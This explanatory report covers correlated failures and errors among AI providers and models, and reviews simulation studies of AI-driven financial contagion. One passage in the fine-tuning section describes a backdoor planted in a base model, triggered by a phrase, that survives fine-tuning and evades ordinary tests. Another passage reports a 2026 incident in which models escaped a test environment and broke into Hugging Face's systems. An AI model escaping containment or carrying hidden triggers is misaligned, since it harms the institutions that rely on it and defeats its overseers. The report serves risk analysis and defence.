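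Anthropic blamed another outage on "unprecedented demand", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. ChatGPT users had been trying Claude in the preceding weeks, so the growth in demand was probably not a sudden response to a rival's failure. The API and business connections mostly kept working, which is mildly reassuring for hospitals and banks. Those institutions could still suffer if thousands of others switched their software to the same API within minutes.

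Poor preparation may limit this danger for now. After the overlapping outages of September 2026, eWeek pointed out that an application built for one provider's API can switch automatically only if somebody has set up the switch in advance. Gateways make this setup easier. If many institutions install them and choose the same backup, their requests could all move to it almost at once, and a precaution that protects one hospital could make the whole system less stable. Banks have a similar effect on each other when they sell assets early to limit their own risk.

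A provider can protect itself by limiting how many requests it accepts. This may stop the cascade and keep the service running for existing customers, but customers switching from a failed provider would have no working backup. A hospital that counts on a second provider therefore needs reserved capacity there as well as an account.

### The case for using the banking tools anyway

A defender of the banking tools could reply that most of these criticisms apply to models of debt, which banking researchers have already moved beyond. Caccioli notes that researchers typically found little contagion once they fitted debt networks to real banks, so they added shared investments and studied how the two interact. On this view, it hardly matters that sharing an AI model creates no debts between hospitals and banks, because debts were never the most important part of the theory.

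*How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (Caccioli et al., 2013) tested the Austrian banking network with debts alone, with shared investments alone, and with both. When the banks' investments were similar enough, debts and shared investments together could make the whole system unstable, even if neither caused large cascades alone. An AI fault could likewise begin as a common-mode failure and then spread through overloaded providers, late payments or diverted patients. A network model could include the interaction between the initial failure and its spread, which the common-factor formula would miss.

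The defender could also say that many of the missing features are easy to add. Hours of slack can replace capital, and an institution can count as failed when an outage outlasts its slack. A curve that relates a provider's response time to its load can replace the effect of sales on prices. Nagaraj and Lee judge that several other banking practices transfer too, including keeping a register of models. They think reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to its possible causes, matters even more for AI agents than for banks.

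This reply is convincing about the form of the models but less so about the numbers they would produce. Banks report their capital and loans in money, whereas modelers would have to estimate a hospital's slack or a provider's spare capacity. Even for banks, missing information can change the results a great deal. Elsinger and colleagues repeated their simulation as if they knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, and assumed that banks spread their loans as evenly as possible. In the version where creditors share everything a failed bank has left, this raised the share of scenarios with contagion from 0.045% to 0.92%, about twentyfold, although the banks' balance sheets were the same.

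## How similar are the errors of different models and fine-tunes?

A backup model protects a hospital against wrong answers only if it is usually right on the cases that the first model gets wrong. That depends on ρ, the correlation between failures. For outages, ρ measures how much users tend to fail on the same days, and for wrong answers it measures how much models tend to get the same cases wrong.

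### How to measure shared error

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, each with four options, and each model gets 20 wrong:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 70 | 10 |
| A is wrong | 10 | 10 |

On the 10 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same wrong option 6 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 20% of 20%, or 4 questions. Researchers summarise such results in several ways:

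| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% | 33% |
| Error correlation, ρ | (0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Chance-corrected agreement | (0.76 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) | 0.31 | 0 |
| Joint failures relative to chance | 0.10 ÷ 0.04 | 2.5 | 1 |

The second row comes from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both are wrong is

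p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the overlap that chance would give, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for chance in a different way. A and B give the same answer on 76 questions, while two independent models as accurate as A and B would agree on about 65. The measure divides the excess agreement, about 11 questions, by the largest possible excess, about 35, which gives roughly 0.31. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

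The last row uses a measure from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022). *Picking on the Same Person* divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. The measure works for any number of systems.

These numbers measure different things. The rate of agreement when both models are wrong doesn't reflect how often both are wrong, so a pair that were both wrong on only 5 questions and agreed on 3 of them would also score 60%. The right measure depends on how an institution uses the second model. A hospital that switches from A to B would still face all 10 joint errors. B is wrong on half of the questions that A gets wrong, although it is wrong on only a fifth overall. A hospital that runs both models and investigates every disagreement would miss only the 6 questions on which they give the same wrong answer.

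### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, it can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it and it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical crops.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. A random draw decides which firm chooses first, and each firm takes the highest candidate still available on its list. Each firm has its own reviewer, who lists the candidates in the right order half the time and in a random order otherwise. The firms can instead use an algorithm that gets the order right 53% of the time but gives both of them the same list. The average value of a firm's hire is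 then:

| | The other firm uses its own reviewer | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses its own reviewer | 6.35 | 6.31 |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 6.47 | 6.33 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each gets 6.33, less than the 6.35 they had with their own reviewers. They do worse because the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up on a shared list that may be wrong, instead of getting a fresh opinion from a separate reviewer.

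The loss is less than half a percent and occurs only if the algorithm is just slightly better than the reviewers. If the algorithm were right 55% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market, but leaves the question open for other models. The theorem also depends on firms competing for the same few candidates. Two hospitals that use one model to read different patients' scans don't compete in this way, so the result doesn't apply to them.

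Bommasani and colleagues looked instead at the people the algorithms evaluate. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gains little if both hospitals' models make the same mistake. They hypothesized that systems which share components, such as training data, fail the same people more often. To test this, they trained models for different prediction tasks, either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same source. The records included German credit contracts and American census surveys.

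Sharing the records usually raised the rate at which all the models failed the same person, though there were several exceptions. Each model's error rate was almost the same whether or not the records were shared, so testing the models one at a time would not have revealed the difference.

### Comparisons of hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors in language models, used two public leaderboards that hold many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice.

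Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. So two leading models from rival providers may share more mistakes than two weaker ones.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their chance-corrected measure. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

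But errors in the answer keys could explain some of it. If a benchmark's key is wrong on a few questions, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on those questions, and their errors will appear perfectly correlated. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so measured similarity would rise even if the models had no weaknesses in common.

In a smaller study that did not use answer keys, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more similar in pairs of more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest provider effect.

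### How many independent opinions?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts ρ into a number that is easier to use. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

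n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions. Some of the models' errors may not be real mistakes, though, because the annotators often disagreed about these sentences.

Such a correlation would greatly weaken the protection that several providers seem to offer. Suppose a large market has five providers with equal shares, all users of one provider make the same errors, and the errors of users of different providers have a correlation of 0.39. The average correlation between users' errors is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.51, about what two independent providers would give. This calculation assumes that every user meets the same cases.

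Choosing a model from another developer may help less than it appears to. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

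Their formula shows why the correlation mattered so little. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one with a model that is wrong only 10% of the time reduces joint errors to 6.3%, even if ρ stays at 0.36. A hospital choosing a backup model should probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

Averages also hide large differences between pairs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. One group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting probably exaggerates similarity, because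 an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the contrast suggests that one published value of ρ can't be used for every task, so an institution would have to test the two models it uses on its own cases.

Comparing models' everyday responses could help identify pairs whose errors are likely to differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses to everyday prompts together. Responses that share more structure compress better as a pair, and models with such responses tended to choose the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. When groups of five models were chosen to differ on this measure, their majority votes gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable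 groups, a useful gain that still left most of the errors in place.

An institution can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

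### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on the first question, and each is wrong alone on one of the other three. In the second, no model is wrong on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is the same. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

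*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted 2.1%. Its predictions match the observed rate for pairs of models but fall further below it as the group grows. Chen compares this to a known weakness of models for pools of loans, which can underestimate the chance that many borrowers default at once. An estimate from 17 problems is rough, and Chen puts the true ratio of the actual rate to the predicted rate between 1.7 and 3.4.

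Question format also affects how often models fail together. On 79 difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model will usually guess right. A model that writes clinical notes has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all available models would fail on the same patient.

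The best medical evidence comes from a small study, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), which tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Physicians graded the answers. All seven systems failed on 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. Many shared failures were to be expected, because the physicians had picked cases likely to defeat the systems, and each system failed on at least three-quarters of them. At those failure rates, independent systems would all have failed on about 6 cases. The observed number is about 1.8 times that, which is the ratio Bommasani and colleagues use. This suggests that the systems share blind spots, but not that the seven are equivalent to one.

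Sometimes one model has the right answer but nobody can tell which. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

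### What fine-tunes inherit

Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model handles the subjects covered by the new examples, so mistakes on other subjects are likely to remain. In Kim and colleagues' data, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text-only model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Among the 349 models on the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement in errors by 7.6 percentage points on average. The errors of most related models are therefore much less alike than those of the Llama pair.

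How organisations adapt a shared base model also affects how much their failures overlap. Bommasani and colleagues adapted a language model to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. Failures overlapped most when they left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Changing all the parameters produced less overlap, but so did changing fewer than one in a thousand, so the share of parameters that two fine-tunes have in common is a poor guide to how similar their failures are.

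In Bommasani and colleagues' image experiments, models trained from scratch on a set of celebrity photographs failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared foundation model, contrary to the hypothesis. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training kept its fine-tunes from learning the oddities of the small photograph set. So if hospitals stopped using a shared foundation model and each trained their own model on the same small public dataset, their errors could become more alike.

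Fine-tunes can also inherit weaknesses that attackers exploit. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents that run on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An attacker can download an open-weight base model, look for wording that misleads it, and try that wording on hospitals and insurers that use its fine-tunes. Some fine-tunes will resist, but this gives the attacker a much better start than guessing.

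Hidden behaviour is harder to find. Someone with access to a base model before its release could train it to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then to do something harmful, such as approve any insurance claim. An insurer's own training examples would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so fine-tuning would do little to remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests would not reveal it. The same phrase could trigger the behaviour in many fine-tuned models at once, and correcting the base model would not fix the copies that institutions had already adapted.

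To find out which institutions are exposed, an analyst needs to know how their models are related. Public repositories such as Hugging Face often record which base model a fine-tune comes from, so the analyst can trace different fine-tunes to a common ancestor. The most popular base models have very wide reach. Bommasani and colleagues noted that users downloaded BERT, an early language model, 24 million times in a single month of 2022, although downloads include repeat copies and are weak evidence of essential use.

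However, developers don't always declare which model theirs was built from. Kim and colleagues had details of base architecture for the open models on Hugging Face, but not consistently for the proprietary models that many institutions rent. They also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. These made up about 22% of all the questions, too many for the match to be a coincidence. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so a map based on declared ancestry would miss the close connection that their shared errors suggest.

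### Reasons to expect less harm in practice

Models with correlated errors can still be the better choice if they are more accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank job applicants. Firms hired the best applicants overall when they used the latest models, whose errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. But when 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors.

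*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as firms that each use a different one. In its simulations, the combined system did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single shared algorithm did somewhat worse. This is a good argument against treating all sharing as harmful, but the combined system benefits from many independent estimates, and Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

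Running one model many times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) averaged 30 estimates from the same small model on questions that need a rough numerical guess. On most question sets, this reduced the typical model's error by about 2%, whereas averaging unbiased, independent estimates would have reduced it by around three-quarters.

Benchmarks may also overstate how alike two users' errors are, because they ask every model the same questions in the same words. Real institutions write different prompts, supply different records and see different patients. In six pairs of *ClinEdge* cases, only the format changed, from multiple choice to free answer, while the patient, image and clinical question stayed the same. The verdict on a system's answer changed in 16 of 42 comparisons, so two hospitals that use the same model in different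 ways will not fail on exactly the same patients. The study of rough numerical guesses is less encouraging, because differences between runs, including different versions of the prompt, accounted for at most 11% of the variation in error in six of the small models.

Human checks could add more variety than a second model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that doctors make more errors when they are tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently, while models invent facts and can change their answers when the same information comes in a different order. But models learn from text that doctors wrote and may pick up the same misleading rules of thumb, so the paper recommends that each hospital measure how much its staff's errors overlap with its model's on the same cases. A doctor who sees the model's answer first may also be less likely to disagree with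 it.

These studies all measure errors that models make in normal operation, not what happens when a provider installs a bad update or an attacker tampers with one model. Such a fault would probably not affect a rival's model, even if the two models usually make many of the same mistakes. A second provider could therefore be a good backup against a sudden fault, provided somebody notices it, but a poor one against a weakness that both models have had since their release.

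## What have the first models of an AI provider's failure found?

In September 2026, two authors published models of what happens to financial institutions when AI services fail. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on one provider and traces its effects through to bank failures. *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI* (Gupta, 2026) models which backup each institution should switch to when some endpoints go down. Seven months earlier, Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, looked in American banks' accounts for evidence that AI already ties the banks together. None of the three papers covers hospitals or utilities.

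### A simulated attack on one provider

Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks. Leytes's model contains 220 invented banks and 60 invented AI providers, including foundation-model companies, hosts and data firms. It has 2,476 links between providers and banks, and 1,400 debts between banks. The average bank uses about 11 providers, and the largest provider serves 194 banks. Leytes chose the probability distributions that generated all of this, and warns against reading any result as a forecast for a real institution.

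Each simulated day has three steps:

1. **Infection.** An infected provider has a 10% chance of infecting each other provider that shares at least one bank with it. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.
2. **Impairment.** Every bank has an impairment score from 0 to 1. Each infected provider may raise the score of each bank it serves by between 0.10 and 0.35. The chance of this is 6 × (the bank's exposure to the provider ÷ its assets) × (0.5 + its dependence on AI).
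3. **Clearing.** Once a bank's score reaches 0.40, the banks exposed to it lose 55% of their exposure multiplied by the score. If it fails, they lose the full 55%. A bank fails when its losses exceed 94% of its capital.

The last step is a version of Furfine's method, and lowering the limit from 100% to 94% of capital stands in for fire sales.

For example, suppose a bank's exposure to one provider equals 5% of its assets and its dependence on AI is 0.46, the average. If the provider is infected, the bank's score has a 29% chance of rising each day. Suppose a second bank, with assets of 100 and capital of 13.5, has lent the first bank 20. When the first bank's score reaches 0.5, the second bank loses 20 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 5.5 and survives. It would also survive the first bank's failure, which would cost it 11. But if it had made two such loans, and one borrower failed while the other had a score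 of 0.5, it would lose 16.5 and fail.

Leytes ran the simulation 150 times, starting from providers of high, middle and low criticality. Criticality here is a score that the computer drew for each provider. The averages were:

| Provider attacked first | Providers infected at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Banks that fail | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
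| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on a top provider destroys, on average, the equivalent of a quarter of the invented banks' combined capital of about $6.4 trillion. In the worst 5% of runs, the loss is more than $3.1 trillion. Attacking two top providers at once causes an average loss of $3.02 trillion, slightly less than twice the loss from one, so this model doesn't produce the extreme pairs found in the simulation of firms in Ecuador.

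### Do providers infect each other?

The headline figure of $1,612 billion is the cost of an epidemic among AI providers. The run starts with one top provider, but 43 of the 60 providers are infected by its peak, as the first column of results shows. The model gives no separate figure for the failure of a single provider.

The epidemic comes from the rule that providers infect each other if they share a client. Leytes calculates a reproduction number, the average number of others that one infected provider would infect at the start:

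0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22.8

Here 41 is meant to be the average number of providers that share a bank with a given provider. This may be a mistake, because 41 is also the average number of banks per provider (2,476 ÷ 60). With so many links, almost every pair of providers probably shares a bank, which would make the reproduction number about 33.

Both numbers are far above 1, the level above which an epidemic can take off. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations of AI agents that compromise each other, a value of only 1.2 was enough for an outbreak to reach 31% of the agents. Leytes uses a 10% daily chance of infection but gives no evidence for it. That chance would have to fall below 0.44% to bring Leytes's number below 1.

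Such a high chance seems hard to justify. The faulty CrowdStrike update didn't spread to other software companies that served the same hospitals. Perplexity failed with Amazon's cloud because it depended on that cloud, not because the two shared a client. An attacker might steal one provider's passwords from a bank and use them to reach another provider, but that would depend on how the bank stored them. Leytes acknowledges that real attacks move through shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

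Attacks can pass from one AI company to another. One of the most widely reported events in Cen and colleagues' map of the AI industry is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Press reports attribute the incident to a previously unknown software flaw. It supports including some spread between providers in cascade models, but not basing that spread on shared clients.

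The published rules also don't seem to produce the published results. Under those rules, an infected provider with 41 neighbours would infect about four of them on the first day. With five providers infected, each remaining neighbour would have a 41% chance of infection the next day. Most of the 60 providers would be infected within a few days, whichever provider was infected first. Yet in the published results, attacks that start at low-criticality providers peak at only six. The code may contain a rule that the paper doesn't describe. Leytes has released the code, so other researchers can check.

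### From faulty AI to bad debts

Leytes considers three kinds of attack: stopping a provider's service, tampering with its model, and stealing its data. All three have the same effect in the simulation. But a bank notices an outage within minutes and can switch to another provider if it has prepared, whereas it may rely on a tampered model for weeks. Infection is also a poor model of an outage, because a provider that has stopped working has nothing to pass on through a shared client.

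Banks in the model cannot switch providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, states that most application developers keep live backups with other providers. If that is right, an outage would impair far fewer than 128 banks.

The step from impaired operations to unpaid debts is even more doubtful. In Leytes's model, a bank with a score of 0.5 costs its lenders 27.5% of what they lent, even though it has not missed a payment. The outages of 2024 and 2025 disrupted several large banks, but the accounts of them mention no lender that lost money on a loan to another bank as a result. Tampering could cause real losses if it lasted for months, for example by making a credit model approve bad loans. But those losses would build up slowly, and the simulations last only 25 to 30 days.

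The published rules also have no step that lowers a bank's impairment score. Once the score passes 0.40, the bank keeps imposing losses on its lenders even after every provider has recovered, which makes a short fault look more like a permanent one.

But the model also seems to leave out most of the harm a faulty AI service would do. Attacks on low-criticality providers impair 12 banks at peak and cause no loss, so the total apparently includes only the consequences of bank failures. It excludes missed fraud, wrongly refused loans and customers who can't reach their money. The $1,612 billion figure could therefore greatly overestimate bad debts and still omit the most common kinds of damage.

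### How much does slow repair matter?

Patch delay is the time a provider takes to repair a compromised service. Leytes reports that each extra day of delay does more damage than the day before, and therefore recommends strict limits on repair times.

The published averages don't support this very well. Doubling the time patches take raises the mean loss by only 45%, from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion, and the number of impaired banks by only 19%, from 128 to 152. Given these figures, if the number of impaired banks rose at an increasing rate as patches took longer, at least 110 would still be impaired when patches arrived four times as fast as normal, which would make fast repair almost useless. The rise probably slows instead, because an attack that has already reached most of the banks has few left to reach. Leytes ran only eight simulations at each delay, so chance could also have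 affected the pattern.

The simulation may not use the patch delays it drew for each provider. These delays average 9 to 15 days, depending on the type of provider, but an 18% chance of recovery each day gives every provider the same average of 5.6 days.

Even so, the direction of the effect is almost certainly right, since a provider that stays faulty for longer does more harm. For AI services, it would help to split the delay into the time until somebody notices the fault and the time it takes to fix it. Providers can often reverse a bad update within hours of learning about it, so tampering may take longer to notice than to fix. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that hidden flaws have less time to accumulate in a technology that companies largely rebuild every few months. But frequent rebuilding also creates more chances to introduce new flaws, and the CrowdStrike failure itself came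 from an update.

### A warning model trained on a formula

Leytes also trained a model to predict which providers would set off a cascade. It scored 0.82, slightly better than a standard method's 0.81, on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is random guessing.

The score says little about real providers, because Leytes wrote the formula that decides which incidents count as cascades. The formula sets the logarithm of the odds of a cascade to

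−2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patch delay in days

For an incident of average severity (0.29) at a provider with a patch delay of 12 days, the chance of a cascade is 33% if the provider's criticality is 15 and 60% if it is 40. The warning model's inputs also include severity, criticality and patch delay, so a high score mainly shows that the model recovered part of the formula from examples of the formula's output.

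The formula doesn't include the number of banks a provider serves, but Leytes reports that this number is the model's most important input, probably because the invented banks tend to choose providers with high criticality. Leytes concedes that simulated labels make the evaluation look better than it should, and that only real data could properly test the model.

### What survives

The most useful part of Leytes's work is the order of events. Many banks first suffer a common-mode failure because they share a provider, and some then damage others through debts. Researchers can keep this structure and replace the doubtful parts, for example by letting failures spread along supply links, ending a bank's impairment when its provider recovers, and treating outages and tampering separately. The quickest test would be to set the chance of infection between providers to zero, which would show how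 much of the loss comes from sharing one provider.

Two of the results also seem plausible without the epidemic. First, far more banks suffer impaired service (128) than fail (8), so counting failed banks is a poor way to measure the disruption. Second, which providers a fault hits matters more than how many it hits. When Leytes simulated an attack on ten low-criticality providers at once, only about 27 banks were impaired at peak, and the mean loss was close to zero. The model partly builds in this second result, since low-criticality providers have fewer clients, but it should hold in any market where a few providers serve most of the banks.

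### Which backup should each institution use?

If institutions can switch providers during an outage, their services keep running, but many of them may start making the same mistakes. Gupta starts from this problem, which Leytes leaves out.

Gupta models institutions that trade on advice from AI endpoints. All institutions on one endpoint receive the same error and trade in the same wrong direction, which pushes prices away from where they should be. Gupta measures risk as the expected square of this price movement. If the endpoints' errors are independent and equally large, the risk is proportional to the sum of the endpoints' squared shares of all trading, which is the Herfindahl index again.

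Suppose eight endpoints each serve an eighth of the trading, and four of them fail. The third column of the table uses 0.39, the error correlation Kohli found when nine models judged pairs of sentences. This value is only an illustration, since errors in trading advice may be more or less strongly correlated than that.

| | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if errors have a correlation of 0.39 |
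|---|---|---|
| All eight endpoints work | 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125 | 0.47 |
| Four fail, and users spread evenly over the rest | 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Four fail, and all their users move to one backup | (5/8)² + 3 × (1/8)² = 0.44 | 0.66 |

Spreading the displaced users evenly avoids 43% of the risk that a common backup would create if endpoints' errors are independent, but only 17% if the errors have a correlation of 0.39. More generally, Gupta proves that if the correlation is γ, risk is (1 − γ) times its value for independent errors, plus γ times its value if everyone used one endpoint. Routing can change only the first term, so it has no effect when the errors are identical.

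The choice of backup also matters much less when few endpoints fail. If one of the eight fails, the risk is 0.156 with a common backup and 0.143 with an even spread. With 100 endpoints, the two risks are almost equal after one failure, but if 50 fail, a common backup gives 13 times the risk of an even spread. Gupta's theorem therefore matters mainly for failures that remove a large part of the market at once, such as the loss of a cloud host that runs half the endpoints.

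An even spread is hard to achieve because each institution usually sends a decision to a single endpoint. If institutions choose at random among K equally good endpoints, the expected risk under Gupta's formula is 1 + (K − 1)/n times that of a perfectly even split. Here n is the effective number of institutions, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of trading. With four endpoints and 100 equal institutions, the extra risk is 3%. If a few giant banks dominate and the effective number is 5, the extra risk is 60%. A provider could therefore have equal numbers of clients at every endpoint while most of the trading depended on one of them.

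Gupta's routing method first gives each surviving endpoint a similar number of institutions, then swaps pairs of displaced institutions whenever that lowers the risk. Gupta tested it on 60 invented markets, each with 48 institutions, six types of asset and six endpoints. When errors were independent, the swaps reduced risk by 6.57% on average after one endpoint failed and by 10.53% after two failed.

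These reductions in risk are relative to routing that already balances the number of institutions, so they don't measure how much worse a common backup would be. They are also reductions in squared price movements, and the typical movement falls by only about 3.3% and 5.4%. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the reductions in risk shrank to 2.58% and 4.54%, and at 0.8 both were below 1%.

To test routing on recorded errors, Gupta gave four OpenAI models 256 problems about rebalancing an investment portfolio, then used half the answers to plan the routing and the other half to evaluate it. Routing reduced risk by 3.30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07% to 4.57%. The models' errors were closely aligned, as one might expect from four models by one company, so routing could do little to reduce risk.

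The models also did very badly at the task, with typical errors of around half the portfolio's value. Only one of the 512 test answers was off by 0.01% of that value or less. A short formula solves these problems exactly, so no bank would need a language model for them. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better. The experiment shows that Gupta's calculation can work with real error data, but the 3.30% is not a sound estimate for today's services.

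Sending every displaced institution to the most accurate surviving model reduced risk by 4.53%, more than the swaps did, although it ignored the limits on how many institutions each model could take. Balancing the sizes of the institutions without regard to the models' errors reduced it by only 0.13%. Gupta gives a condition for when concentration is best. For example, if one model's typical error is a quarter larger than another's, every user should go to the better one once the correlation between the two models' errors reaches 0.8. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a backup's accuracy matters more than who made it. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models err more alike in simulated markets. If that also holds outside those markets, Gupta's condition implies that routing may help less as models improve.

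Switching to the best surviving model may be the right choice for avoiding errors, but it could interrupt service because everyone else's requests will also go there and may overload it. Gupta's limits on the number of institutions per endpoint reflect this risk, but Gupta's model has no delays or retries, and its endpoints never fail because of their load.

The result also depends on a market, where traders' errors add up in one price. This is why Gupta squares the total. If hospitals moved to a common backup as accurate as the others, the average number of wrong answers would stay the same, but many hospitals would be more likely to get wrong answers at the same time.

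### Does any study measure provider overlap?

Leytes and Gupta both invented the links between institutions and AI services. Kikuchi's study uses records of 809 real American bank holding companies from 2018 to 2025, and it defines the quantity that the other two needed. In its theory, the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions is

baseline correlation + δ × (both banks use generative AI) × (provider overlap)

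The middle term is 1 if both banks have adopted generative AI and 0 otherwise. Provider overlap runs from 0 to 1 and is high if, for example, both banks use GPT-4 or the same cloud company. δ would measure how much a shared provider makes banks' decisions move together. An estimate would be valuable, but Kikuchi had no data on which providers the banks used, so the study did not measure overlap or estimate δ.

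The study infers whether a bank has adopted generative AI from words in its regulatory filings, and how closely two banks are connected from how similar they are in size. The words include "ChatGPT" and "large language model" but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which banks used long before generative AI. A pair of banks in which one is ten times as large as the other still gets about 46% of the weight of an equal-sized pair. Two banks of the same size would count as closely connected even if one used Claude and the other used GPT on a different cloud.

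Kikuchi then estimated how a bank's profits depend on its own AI adoption and on the average adoption of its peers. If all of a bank's peers mentioned AI instead of none, the direct effect would be to raise its return on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' capital) by 0.68 percentage points, or by 3.13 points for large banks. Kikuchi concludes that the largest American banks have become "algorithmically coupled" and that a fault in a widely used model could hit them together.

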